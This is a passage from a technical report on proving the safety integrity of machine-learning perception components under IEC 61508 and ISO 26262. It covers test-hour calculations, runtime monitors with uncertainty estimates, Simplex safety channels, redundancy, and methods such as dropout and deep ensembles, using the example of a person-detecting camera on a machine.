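Braband and Schäbe give 300 million hours of testing for SIL 4, based on the upper end of that level's failure-rate range. The failure-rate limits for SIL 1 and SIL 4 differ by a factor of 1,000, but Braband and Schäbe's test hours for the two levels differ by a factor of only 100, so one of their two figures is probably a mistake.

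Ladkin and Littlewood use the upper end throughout. The choice can decide the outcome of an assessment. They describe a client who has about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system and wants to use it for a SIL 3 function. The client has three times the hours required by their table, but only a third of those required by Annex D.

Analog Devices suggests that IEC may have chosen the lower end to be conservative, or because it assumed that the software was only one part of a safety function and was allotted about a tenth of the permitted failures. The second explanation fits the camera well, because the network shares its SIL 2 limit with the lens, the controller and the contactors. If the risk assessment produced a specific target, dividing three by the network's share of that target makes more sense than using either end of the band.

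According to Analog Devices, the automotive standard ISO 26262 requires only 70 per cent confidence for a claim based on service history. This lowers the multiplier from 3 to 1.2, so a limit of 10⁻⁷ an hour requires 12 million hours of service instead of 30 million.

None of these figures is a pass mark for a learned component. Annex D is guidance for existing software, such as operating systems and compilers. Ladkin (2015) notes in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* that IEC 61508 has no numerical limits for software itself. He and Littlewood nevertheless argue that software inherits a reliability requirement from the function it helps to perform, and that developers should routinely show they have met it. A network can't rely on a long-established development process as conventional software can, so the case for its reliability depends more on test results.

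### From images to hours

Developers usually report errors per image, while PFH is a rate per hour. The conversion is

failures per hour = decisions per hour × probability of a dangerous error per decision

Lohn's required accuracy of 0.99999997 comes from this conversion. A system that processes ten images a second processes 36 million in 1,000 hours, so one failure in that time is an error rate of 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ per image. The upper limit of SIL 2 is a thousand times stricter and would allow only 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ per image.

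The difficulty is defining a single decision. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) counts obstacles instead of images, and assumes that a car meets one obstacle a minute in the city and one an hour in the countryside. A network that misses one obstacle in 1,000 then fails 0.06 times an hour in the city and 0.001 times an hour in the countryside, a sixtyfold difference. At ten images a second, counting images would give a city failure rate 600 times higher than counting obstacles.

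The test has to use whole approaches, because the error rate per image isn't enough to calculate how often the machine would fail to stop in time. Suppose the network misses a person in 5 per cent of images, and the machine stops in time if the network detects the person in any one of ten successive images. If the errors were independent, the network would miss the person in all ten images about once in 10¹³ approaches. If it always repeated its first mistake, it would miss the person in all ten once in twenty approaches. The true figure generally lies somewhere between the two.

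To show that the camera meets its SIL 2 limit of one miss in ten million approaches, a test would need 30 million approaches without a miss. At one staged approach every ten seconds, that would take nine and a half years. A computer could process recordings much faster, but someone would still have to record 30 million separate approaches and check what each one shows.

The accuracy figures that Lohn compared with these targets are from 2020 and are out of date. The best networks then chose the right label for somewhat under 90 per cent of the photographs in ImageNet, a public collection of labelled pictures, and included the right label in their first five guesses for somewhat under 100 per cent. Lohn calculated that, at the five-guess error rate, a system could attempt no more than one image every ten hours and still meet the loosest target in aviation. Labelling photographs isn't a safety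 function, and these scores reveal little about how well a present-day person detector works. The targets haven't changed, though. A detector that missed only one approaching person in 10,000 would, at ten approaches an hour, miss one every 1,000 hours, which is a hundred times the highest failure rate that SIL 1 allows.

### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes independent tests, and IEC requires them to be independent with respect to the cause of a failure. Images from the same video can easily violate this condition. Suppose a team films 300 approaches and takes 100 images from each. If the network overlooks somebody because of a dark coat, it may do so in all 100 images of that approach. The team therefore has evidence from 300 demands, just enough for the upper PFD limit of SIL 2. Counting all 30,000 images as independent tests would wrongly suggest that it had enough for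 the upper limit of SIL 4. If the same ten employees made all 300 approaches, the team has evidence from fewer than 300 independent demands.

A network with fixed weights can more easily meet one assumption of the statistics, that the software's response depends only on the current input. Ladkin doubts that anyone can show this for an operating system, whose state depends on everything that has happened since it started. A network that classifies single images keeps no state from one image to the next. If the system combines images over time, testers can treat each approach as one input and reset the system between approaches. Ladkin describes a similar solution for protection systems in nuclear plants.

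Unrepresentative test data are harder to deal with. IEC requires the test inputs to have the same distribution as the inputs in service, though for operating experience it asks only for a "similar" profile. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the profile must be "identical". In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches software into a maintenance mode in which it no longer performs its safety function. The operating records don't contain that combination. A new user whose inputs match the records, except that they occasionally include it, will see failures that nobody would have expected from the statistics.

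For the camera, the equivalent might be a change from summer to winter. A test of 2,995 summer approaches without a miss supports a PFD below 0.001. If one winter approach in fifty involves a hooded coat, and the network misses half of the people who wear one, the PFD in winter is at least 0.01, although the test result still holds for summer. Staff, clothing and lighting change in a factory, so the distribution in use can never be fully identical to the one tested. A claim from testing therefore needs written limits on where and when it applies, and somebody has to check that the site stays within them.

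The same paper also describes software whose developer assured assessors that it didn't depend on satellite positioning. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. Years of records from sites with good reception would not have exposed this dependence.

Statistical learning theory offers bounds on how much worse a network will do on new data than on its training data, but they don't solve this problem. Delseny and colleagues examine a classic bound that depends on the number of training examples and a measure of the network's complexity. With a complexity of 10⁵, keeping the gap within 10⁻⁵ would take around 10¹⁵ examples. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, hope to use newer bounds in hazard analysis, but concede that these still differ from measured errors by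 orders of magnitude. By contrast, a test with no errors on about 300,000 fresh, independent cases would support an error rate of 10⁻⁵ however complex the network is. Both approaches assume that the data resemble the inputs in service, so neither helps with the hooded coats.

The calculation assumes that testers notice every failure, so labelling errors affect it. For most software, a tester can work out the right answer from the specification. For an image, the right answer is usually a label assigned by a person. If the labeller and the network both miss the same shaded figure, the test records a correct "clear". When labels reveal only half of the network's misses, a clean run supports a limit twice as high as the formula gives, and the team needs twice as many cases to support the original limit. Mistakes in the other direction are less dangerous. If one label in 1,000 wrongly reports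 a person, a perfect network will appear to fail about three times in 2,995 cases. The team can recheck those images, but checking only disagreements won't find errors that the network and labeller share.

Service records are worse in this respect. The camera's failure to detect a person goes unrecorded if nobody is hurt, and is hidden if a light barrier stops the machine in time. Analog Devices lists unreported minor failures and failures hidden by redundancy among the weaknesses of claims based on service history.

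Retraining a component removes the basis for counting its earlier experience. IEC allows experience from several sites to be combined only if the software version is identical, which Kaindl and Kramer take to mean without a single change. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observe that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be a long run without failures. A programmer who corrects one line can at least argue that the rest of the program is unchanged, but retraining on a few hundred pictures of hooded coats can shift every weight in a network, so the network might start to miss people it used to detect.

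A team with recorded test cases can rerun them on the new version in an hour, but repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. A network exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of a clean run. If the team tries twenty such versions on separate tests, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. Reusing the same recordings changes the figure, but the team is still selecting a version partly for its luck. The team also cannot use a recording as a test once it has been used in training.

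### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini asked how far such evidence could support the strictest requirements, such as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures an hour in an airliner. They didn't consider that figure absurd, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over thirty years, and the aircraft will have many critical systems. But by the formula, showing that a system meets the requirement would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure.

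Finding and fixing faults doesn't get a system to the required level much faster either. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failures from the testing of a command and control system. The estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 time units after the 40th failure and 1,054 after the 130th. Total testing time grew almost twelvefold between those two points, while the estimate improved less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures appear early and get fixed. The rest take longer and longer to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. Although one such fault hardly matters, a thousand of them together would cause a failure every five years.

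A network's errors probably follow a similar pattern, with a few common kinds of miss that retraining soon removes and many rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini also considered models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice. They concluded that combining all this evidence raises the level developers can demonstrate, but not nearly enough for the strictest requirements.

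Ladkin cites a paper on this difficulty from the same year, in which Butler and Finelli argue that quantifying the reliability of life-critical software is infeasible. Treating the program as a black box leads to the test times above. Modelling its inner structure doesn't avoid this testing, because somebody has to confirm the model's assumptions. For example, if two versions each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million. But somebody has to show that the failures are independent, and confirming the joint rate takes about 3 million demands, as many as testing the pair directly. Independence would be a poor assumption for two networks trained on similar pictures, since both training sets may lack hooded coats. For the same reason, a monitor that rejects doubtful outputs needs its own test data.

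*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that Part 3 of the IEC standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, but Part 7 recognises that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult. Many practitioners also doubt the method at much lower levels. A mailing-list post, *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, describes a general feeling among people working on the standard that companies are unlikely to have enough data of the required quality even for SIL 2.

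### What prior evidence buys

The formula doesn't include anything the developer knew before the test. Bayesian inference does, by starting with a probability for each possible failure rate and updating these probabilities with the test results. The obvious objection is that nobody can justify all of the starting probabilities. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two statements that the developer can defend, and uses the most pessimistic assumption about the rest.

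Suppose earlier evidence justifies a probability θ that the camera's PFD is no higher than g = 0.001, and the target is p = 0.01. The pessimistic assumption puts the remaining probability just above 0.01. A much worse camera would soon fail the test, so one just over the limit is the hardest to rule out. The method also assumes that a good camera is only just good enough, with a PFD of exactly 0.001. After n approaches without a miss, the probability that the camera meets the target is at least

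θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For this to reach 95 per cent, the developer needs to test 326 approaches if θ is 0.5, 173 if it is 0.8, and 83 if it is 0.9. Even odds beforehand require slightly more testing than the 299 approaches of the ordinary formula, partly because a 95 per cent probability of meeting the target is a stronger claim than 95 per cent confidence. If θ is already 0.95, the developer has assumed the conclusion and needs no test. An assessor should therefore examine the source of θ at least as closely as the test.

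This makes retraining less of a problem. Results from the previous version no longer count as test cases, but they may support a value of θ for the new one, provided the developer can argue that the two behave alike. But the saving is modest. At the upper PFH limit of SIL 4, with 90 per cent prior confidence in a rate ten times lower, the test shrinks from 300 million hours to 83 million. The developer also still needs independent cases, representative data and correct labels.

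A different kind of prior belief supports a much stronger claim. Ladkin and Littlewood mention work from 2013 that combines operating history with evidence that a program contains no faults. If that evidence justifies 90 per cent confidence that the program is fault-free, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that it will never fail, however long it runs. After n demands without a failure, even the most pessimistic assumption about the other 10 per cent gives an expected PFD of only about 0.04/n, or 0.00013 after 299 demands. Such confidence may be reasonable for a few dozen lines of formally verified stop logic, but not for the camera's network, because its developers already know that it makes mistakes.

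## How can an uncertainty estimate make a fallible model safer?

An uncertainty estimate affects safety only when something acts on it. Usually, a monitor compares the estimate with a threshold and accepts or rejects the network's output. A rejection triggers a fallback, such as stopping the machine. The network makes as many mistakes as before, but fewer of them reach the machine. The safety gain depends on the share of dangerous mistakes that the monitor accepts, and establishing that share by testing takes as many cases as testing the whole chain.

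### The loop and the errors that get through

Suppose someone walks towards the machine. If the network answers "person", the machine stops, whatever the estimate. If it answers "clear", the monitor looks at the estimate. A low chance of error lets the blade keep turning, and a high one stops it. The dangerous case is a "clear" that is wrong and that the monitor accepts, which is a residual dangerous error. Its rate is

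residual dangerous errors per decision = e × m

where e is the rate of dangerous model errors and m is the share of those errors that the monitor accepts. A decision here means one whole approach by a person, not one image.

Suppose the network misses one approach in 100 (e = 0.01) and the monitor accepts one miss in 20 (m = 0.05). The residual rate is 0.0005, or one approach in 2,000. Read as PFDs, these rates put the network alone in the SIL 1 band and the network with its monitor in the SIL 3 band. Reading them as PFDs is valid only when demands are rare, as they are for a network that watches for flames in a plant that has a fire once in ten years. SIL 3 also has requirements beyond the failure rate, and these still apply.

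At ten approaches an hour, the same pair fails 0.005 times an hour, or once every 200 hours. The upper limit of SIL 1 is 0.00001 an hour, which is 500 times lower. Meeting that limit requires e × m to fall to 0.000001. If the network stays as it is, m has to fall to 0.0001, so the monitor may accept only one in 10,000 of the network's misses.

The product is correct only if the fallback always works. If m is 0.0001, a fallback that fails in one of every 1,000 rejections would raise the total to 0.01 × 0.0011, eleven times the target. A fallback that comes too late also fails, so *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) counts both missed classifications and missed deadlines as failures when the detector doesn't override them.

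*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines a model's failure probability over its inputs, each weighted by how often it occurs in operation. The value of m, the share of the model's misses that the monitor fails to catch, also depends on how often each input occurs. If the monitor catches every miss except those involving hooded coats, m might be 0.05 in summer and 0.5 in winter.

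### What it takes to prove that the monitor works

The formula for a test without failures requires about 30,000 network misses, all rejected by the monitor, to show with 95 per cent confidence that m is below 0.0001. The network misses one approach in 100, so the team needs about 3 million labelled approaches to collect them. Testing the whole chain against its target of 0.000001 takes the same number, because 3/m misses, at a rate of e per approach, require 3/(e × m) approaches. At one staged approach every ten seconds, either test would run continuously for almost a year.

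Published experiments are far smaller. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor for a simulated car's pedestrian detector. Their rule required the detector to report any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames. In 100 difficult scenarios, with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times and the monitor missed two of the failures. That gives an m of about 0.065, but with only 31 failures the true value could be as high as 0.19 at 95 per cent confidence. They also defined failures by the same rule that the monitor checks, which probably overstates its performance. In both missed cases, the network had classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence.

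Operating records don't supply the missing evidence, because most misses that the monitor accepts go unrecorded. *CUBICS* (2026) observes that run-time monitors typically report whether the system has violated a constraint but don't quantify confidence in a failure probability.

Developers could collect misses faster by staging only difficult approaches, with dark coats and poor light. If the network misses one in five of these, 150,000 approaches produce 30,000 misses. The staged cases must still be representative of those the network encounters in service.

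Independence would reduce the testing needed by much more. Suppose the monitor is a second detector that looks for people itself, and it misses them equally often whether or not the network has seen them. The team can then measure m on ordinary approaches. About 30,000 approaches would establish the monitor's rate and 299 the network's, and the same recordings could be used for both. This doesn't work for an uncertainty estimate, which has no miss to catch when the network is right, so its m can only be measured on the network's misses.

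### Shared causes of failure

Even two separate detectors are rarely independent. Suppose one approach in 100 happens in fog, each detector misses half of the people in fog, and neither misses anyone in clear air. Each then has a miss rate of 0.005, and multiplying the two rates gives 0.000025. But in fog both detectors miss the same person a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5), so the true joint miss rate is 0.0025, a hundred times higher. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, describe this problem as well known for pairs of software channels.

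An uncertainty estimate computed inside the network has even more in common with it, because both use the same image and weights and are affected by the same gaps in the training data. If the network has learned to treat grey overalls as part of the wall, its internal values may look normal when it makes that mistake again.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues measured this effect in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), using a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One of their monitors checks whether the network's internal values lie in the range they had for correct detections. On ordinary test images, it caught about 20 per cent of the network's errors while rejecting about 11 per cent of all images. When the team added strong random noise, both the network and the monitor got worse. The network was wrong on 82 per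 cent of the noisy images. The monitor caught only 6 per cent of those errors while rejecting 13 per cent of all images, so it did worse than rejecting images at random.

A separately trained monitor removes some of the causes that make a model and its monitor fail together. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) proposes a second model that predicts the safety risk of the first model's output and can trigger a fallback. The monitor has its own weights but takes the same inputs, so a fogged camera lens affects both models.

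Some designers try to demonstrate independence instead of assuming it. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) does so for driverless freight trains with two detection channels. The method identifies the pixels that were essential to each channel's result and tests whether the two sets are statistically independent. If they are, the paper multiplies the two miss rates. It excludes fog, sandstorms and snow, which it treats as a common cause that the system can detect. The weak point is inferring independent misses from independent pixels, because two detectors could rely on different parts of a picture and still both overlook a person who is the same colour as the background.

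Retraining a model can make its safety monitor less effective, even if the monitor itself doesn't change. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli found this in simulated driving (*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, 2022), where a round of training could even make the learned controller safer but the vehicle less safe. In the formula, if retraining cuts e from 0.01 to 0.006 but mainly removes misses that the monitor used to catch, m might rise from 0.05 to 0.1, which would raise the product from 0.0005 to 0.0006. A team that retrains the network therefore has to measure m again.

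### A separate channel that can override the model

The alternative is a safety channel that measures the hazard directly, without relying on the network's confidence. It uses conventional software, and preferably its own sensor, and overrides the network when the two disagree. Engineers call this a Simplex architecture, in which a simple element that they can verify constrains a complex one that they can't.

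Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe such a channel for a car. A lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, feeds a conventional algorithm that groups the returned points into obstacles. Geometry guarantees that the algorithm detects an obstacle of height y at distance x whenever

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. The algorithm may overlook small, distant obstacles, so the guarantee comes with a maximum speed at which the car can still stop in time. In ten simulated runs with a parked obstacle that the network had missed, the network alone crashed every time. With the lidar channel, the car stopped every time.

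Unlike a measured m, this evidence doesn't require collecting thousands of misses, because the argument covers every obstacle that satisfies the inequality, whatever the network does. Bansal and colleagues say that uncertainty estimates can flag doubtful outputs but don't provide deterministic guarantees. Their own guarantee holds only if all sensors work and all obstacles stand still or move away from the car. People walking up to a machine are moving towards it, so the camera's designers would need a new analysis that includes walking speed.

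A simple channel also offers a way round the independence problem. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a pair in which channel A is known to be fallible, while channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may contain no faults at all. They show that

PFD of the pair ≤ (PFD of A) × (probability that B is not perfect)

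The multiplication is valid here because B's perfection doesn't vary with the demand. Fog may make B more likely to fail, but it can't change whether B's program contains a fault. If the network misses one approach in 100 and we are 95 per cent confident that B is perfect, the bound is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. This is the same figure as before, but this time the 0.05 comes from analysis.

The bound is less useful for the busy machine, because reaching 0.000001 per approach would take 99.99 per cent confidence in perfection, which few assessors would accept for any program. The confidence figure is also a judgement. *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, examines how to reason cautiously when neither number is certain. Developers can't use the argument from possible perfection for an uncertainty estimate. They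 have usually seen the estimate accept errors, so the probability that it isn't perfect is 1.

### False alarms

A monitor that rejects everything has an m of zero, but the machine never runs, so m needs to be reported with a measure of lost operation. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures: safety gain (the hazard the monitor removes), residual hazard (the hazard that remains) and availability cost (the loss of normal operation). When every error counts equally, residual hazard is e × m.

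Dario and colleagues report these measures for three monitors on 2,212 runway images, of which the network got 20.2 per cent wrong. They counted any missed, spurious or badly placed runway as an error, so not all of the errors would be dangerous. The percentages and values of m below follow from their results.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's position and angle | 20.5% | 23% | 0.77 |
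| Brightness and similar image properties | 19.1% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Network's internal values | 10.6% | 20% | 0.80 |
| All three in series | 40.8% | 48% | 0.52 |

If a monitor rejected images at random, the percentage of errors it caught would match the percentage of images it rejected. On these images, the first two monitors did barely better than random rejection, and only the one inside the network did clearly better. Together, the three monitors halved the residual hazard, but they also rejected images that the network had got right, and these made up 31.1 per cent of the whole set. Dario and colleagues consider the resulting availability too low for safety-critical systems.

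Even a low false-alarm rate can cause frequent stops when a monitor checks many images a second. At ten images a second, a monitor that wrongly rejects one image in 10,000, and stops the machine each time, causes 3.6 stops an hour. Staff who have to restart a machine that often may well disable the protection, which makes m equal to 1. Requiring several rejections in a row reduces the number of stops, but it also delays the fallback and means that brief warnings don't trigger it.

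Yang and Wang saw no false alarms in 100 ordinary driving scenarios, but they point out that this result is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6 per cent, or about one in 28 scenarios. They also warn that sudden braking on a clear road is itself a hazard.

Better information can reduce false alarms in a separate channel too. The earlier version of the lidar channel stopped the car for any nearby obstacle, even one in the next lane. The car completed its route in one of ten simulated runs with such an obstacle. Bansal and colleagues then let the channel use the network's lane markings, so that it eased off the throttle instead of stopping for obstacles outside the lane. The car completed seven of ten routes, still without a collision.

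This brings a learned output into the safety channel, which designers normally avoid. Bansal and colleagues prove that the channel must never use anything upstream of the function it guards, such as a shared preprocessing step, because one fault could then corrupt both the channel and the function. They allow lane detection because it neither feeds obstacle detection nor depends on it. This criterion for independence seems too lenient. In their test, the same network computes lanes and obstacles from the same sensor data, so glare could spoil both at once. Their analysis shows that if both fail, the new design is more likely to fail than the old one, and they exclude this case from their guarantee.

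They also tried having the safety channel send the obstacle's location to the driving software before overriding it. The software can then propose a new path, which the channel checks, and the fallback remains available if that path isn't safe. In a different simulator, 29 of 39 runs reached their destination this way.

### Systems that cannot simply stop

Stopping is safe for a blade, less safe for a car on a motorway, and impossible for an aircraft in the air. Lohn notes that detecting unfamiliar inputs is directly valuable where the system can fall back on a safe mode, such as handing control to a driver, but less so as automation increases and no driver is ready to take over.

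Yang and Wang distinguish three kinds of fallback. A fail-safe system moves to a state of minimal risk, such as a controlled stop. A fail-operational system switches to a backup to keep running, such as a simple controller without AI. A fail-degraded system keeps running with reduced performance, as when a car slows down and leaves more distance. The last two need something that still works when the network fails, which the designers must also build and justify.

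If the fallback can cause harm, false alarms become part of the safety calculation:

risk per decision = e × m + r × h

where r is the share of all decisions that the monitor rejects and h is the chance that a rejection causes harm. Suppose a car's monitor rejects 5 per cent of decisions and one sudden stop in 50 leads to a rear-end collision. The second term is 0.001, twice the residual error rate of 0.0005 from the earlier example. A stricter threshold would lower m and raise r, and could make the car more dangerous overall. For a system like this, the best threshold can't be found from the network's errors alone. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes one way to measure both effects: replay the same simulated drives with and without the monitor, then count the dangerous events it prevented and the interventions nobody needed.

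### The level of the monitor and the combination of levels

If the machine's safety depends on the monitor, the monitor is part of the safety function and needs its own safety integrity level. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) proposes giving the monitor the full SIL or ASIL that the risk assessment assigned to the network. The network can then count as not safety-related if it is sufficiently independent of the monitor and the designers have analysed and removed common causes of failure.

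This arrangement is simple to assess, but it ignores the network's accuracy. It sets e to 1 in the formula, so m alone has to meet the target. A light barrier can do that because it detects people without the network, but it is nearly impossible for an uncertainty estimate. A team could develop the threshold comparison, which is one line of code, to a high systematic capability, but the estimate itself comes from a learned component. The label "SIL 3 monitor" might therefore cover only the comparison and not the quality of the estimate.

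With redundancy, both parts count toward the safety claim. If two networks watch the same area and either can stop the machine, the joint miss rate is again e × m, where m is now the share of the first network's misses that the second repeats. Hardware engineers have long allowed for such overlap. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) includes the probability that a failure in one working channel immediately affects all the others. Two channels with a PFD of 0.009 each would have a joint PFD of 0.00008 if they were independent. If they share a tenth of their failures, the figure is about 0.00097, only just inside SIL 3. If they share a fifth, it is about 0.0019, and the pair is back in SIL 2.

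Morikawa and Matsubara suggest using three or more networks, each with its own model, training data and development team, or with different kinds of input. They draw on ISO 26262, which requires no safety measures against combinations of three or more independent hardware faults. They acknowledge that each network may still need measures against systematic failures at the original level, which would remove much of the benefit.

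ASIL decomposition is the formal way to share a safety requirement between components in a car. According to Lohn, two ASIL B components can together meet ASIL D, and an A and a B can meet ASIL C, if the components are properly independent and redundant. Both examples fit a sum in which A counts as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4. Yang and Wang argue that their monitor, verified to ASIL B, could support a network responsible for an ASIL D function. By the same sum, the network would also have to reach ASIL B, and they don't show how it would.

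IEC 61508 is more restrictive for software. *Propagation of Uncertainty in Risk Analysis and Safety Integrity Level Composition* (Braband and Schäbe, 2015) explains that the standard lets two SIL 2 software elements form a SIL 3 element, but only once, so two such pairs cannot form a SIL 4 element. For hardware, the standard permits a more general decomposition, as ISO 26262 does. Braband and Schäbe regard these rules as conflicting.

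Braband and Schäbe also object to the arithmetic, because failure rates are estimates and multiplying two estimates widens the margin of error. Suppose a component's failure rate is 0.55 of the upper limit of its band, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Three standard deviations either way just fit inside the band. If the rate is then reduced by a factor of ten, and that factor is uncertain by 30 per cent, the standard deviation grows to about 0.23 of the new band's limit. The range now extends to 1.24 times that limit. They conclude that combining components of one level doesn't generally achieve the next, and that each component would have to meet stricter requirements than its level normally sets.

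An overshoot of 24 per cent is small compared with the effect of shared failures, which multiplied the result by more than ten in the example with two channels. But the 30 per cent is optimistic for a learned monitor, because the upper bound on m in Yang and Wang's experiment was about three times the measured value.

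## What can confidence scores, dropout, ensembles and evidential networks support?

The uncertainty estimate a monitor uses largely determines how many dangerous errors it accepts. For neural networks, most estimates come from six families of methods: softmax confidence, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, Bayesian approximations, distance-aware networks and evidential networks. All six can rank outputs from less to more doubtful. Deep ensembles have the best overall record in the broadest recent comparison, though their lead over an ordinary network can be small. None provides an upper limit on the error rate, so developers still have to measure m, the share of dangerous errors that the monitor accepts.

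That comparison, from the paper *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), covers 23 methods on image classification. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning*, Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) tested eight techniques on pulse signals from optical sensors on the skin. Neither study involves a function with a SIL, but both show how the methods behave on data that the developers held back.

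### Softmax confidence and temperature scaling

The last layer of a classifier gives each class k a raw score z_k, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

An ordinary network uses a softmax temperature of T = 1. If the camera's network gives "clear" a logit of 4 and "person" a logit of 0, its confidence in "clear" is 0.98. This score needs no extra computation, because the network already produces it, and the same image always gets the same score. Reading the score as a probability assumes that new images resemble the training images and that training did not make the network overconfident.

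Temperature scaling corrects scores that are too high or too low overall. The developer takes labelled images that the network has not trained on and chooses the temperature T that makes the correct labels most probable. For an overconfident network, T is above 1. With T = 2, the confidence in "clear" falls from 0.98 to 0.88. The class with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

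With only two classes, temperature scaling also leaves the order of the images by confidence unchanged. Suppose a monitor rejects the 5 per cent of "clear" answers with the lowest confidence. After scaling, the threshold has a different value, but the monitor rejects exactly the same images and m doesn't change. The scores may be closer to the truth on average, but they contain no new information for the monitor to use. With many classes, the order can change, sometimes for the worse.

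### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a training technique. At each step, the software sets a random selection of the network's internal values to zero, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Monte Carlo dropout continues this in service. The network processes the same image S times with different values switched off, and the software averages the results:

p̄ = (1/S) Σ_s p_s

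The spread of the S outputs indicates the network's uncertainty. Training takes no more computation than for any network with dropout, but each image needs S passes through the network. Hofman and colleagues used 100, which would mean 1,000 passes a second for a camera taking ten images a second.

The result is also random. Suppose a monitor accepts averages above 0.95, and an image's long-run average is 0.94, so the monitor should reject it. If single passes have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 100 passes has a standard error of 0.01, and the monitor accepts the image in about 16 per cent of attempts. A developer can remove the randomness by using the same selections every time, but the sampling error for that image then becomes fixed.

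The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) traces Monte Carlo dropout to a 2016 paper by Gal and Ghahramani, who interpreted dropout as approximate Bayesian inference. Under this interpretation, running the network repeatedly with dropout active approximates sampling from all the networks that could plausibly have produced the training data.

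Critics object that the sample is far too narrow because every pass is a variation on one trained network, whereas networks trained from different starting points reach quite different solutions. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that dropout tends to underestimate lack of knowledge, particularly on inputs far from the training data. They also point out that the dropout rate controls both how strongly dropout constrains the network during training and how large the reported uncertainty is. Changing the rate from 5 to 50 per cent can therefore change the reported uncertainty even when the data stay the same.

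Defenders have answered the second objection by letting the network learn its dropout rates from the data, and others have tried less restrictive approximations. A more practical reply is that the method may work well enough whatever its theory. On heart rhythms, Bench and colleagues found dropout and deep ensembles comparable for both classes, with no sign of the ensembles' supposed advantage. However, they used a dropout rate of only 5 per cent and expected larger differences at higher rates. The Bayesian interpretation is too weak to replace test results in a safety argument, and the dispute matters there mainly if the developer wants to use it that way.

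### Deep ensembles

To build a deep ensemble, a developer trains M networks on the same data from different random starting weights and averages their probabilities. Training, memory and run-time computation all grow M-fold. Gillis and Trappenberg describe M = 5 as common, with diminishing returns beyond that. The weights are fixed after training, so the ensemble always gives the same answer for the same image. The method assumes that separately trained networks will give different answers where the data don't determine the right one.

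This makes it possible to split the total uncertainty into noise, on which the members agree, and disagreement between them. The usual measure is entropy, H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k, which for two classes runs from 0 bits (certain) to 1 bit (even odds). The split is

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + (1/M) Σ_m KL(p_m ‖ p̄)

where p_m is the answer of member m and KL measures how far it lies from the average. The table applies this to an ensemble of two networks and three images, each of which shows a person.

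| Image | Probability of "person" from each network | Average | Total (bits) | Noise (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey shape at dusk | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Wheelchair user | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Worker in a hooded coat | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The averages for the grey shape and the wheelchair user are identical, and only the split between noise and disagreement shows that more training pictures would probably help with the wheelchair user. The hooded coat is the dangerous case because a monitor would accept the wrong answer. Both networks were trained on the same pictures, none of which showed such a coat, and both classified it as background. The ensemble's output shows neither noise nor disagreement.

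Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between noise and lack of knowledge a modelling convention rather than a property of the data, since what counts as noise depends on the model and its inputs. They also cite work showing that the disagreement term can underestimate lack of knowledge when there are many classes. Hofman and colleagues replaced entropy with a measure based only on each member's top label, which gives zero disagreement whenever all members choose the same label. This hardly affected how well most methods found errors, but it made unfamiliar images much harder to detect.

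Some ensembles save computing resources by sharing most of their weights between members, but the members then disagree much less. BatchEnsemble, for instance, keeps one set of weights and gives each member only a small multiplicative adjustment. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, a 2026 study found that its members behave almost identically, so the ensemble acts much like a single network.

### Bayesian and last-layer approximations

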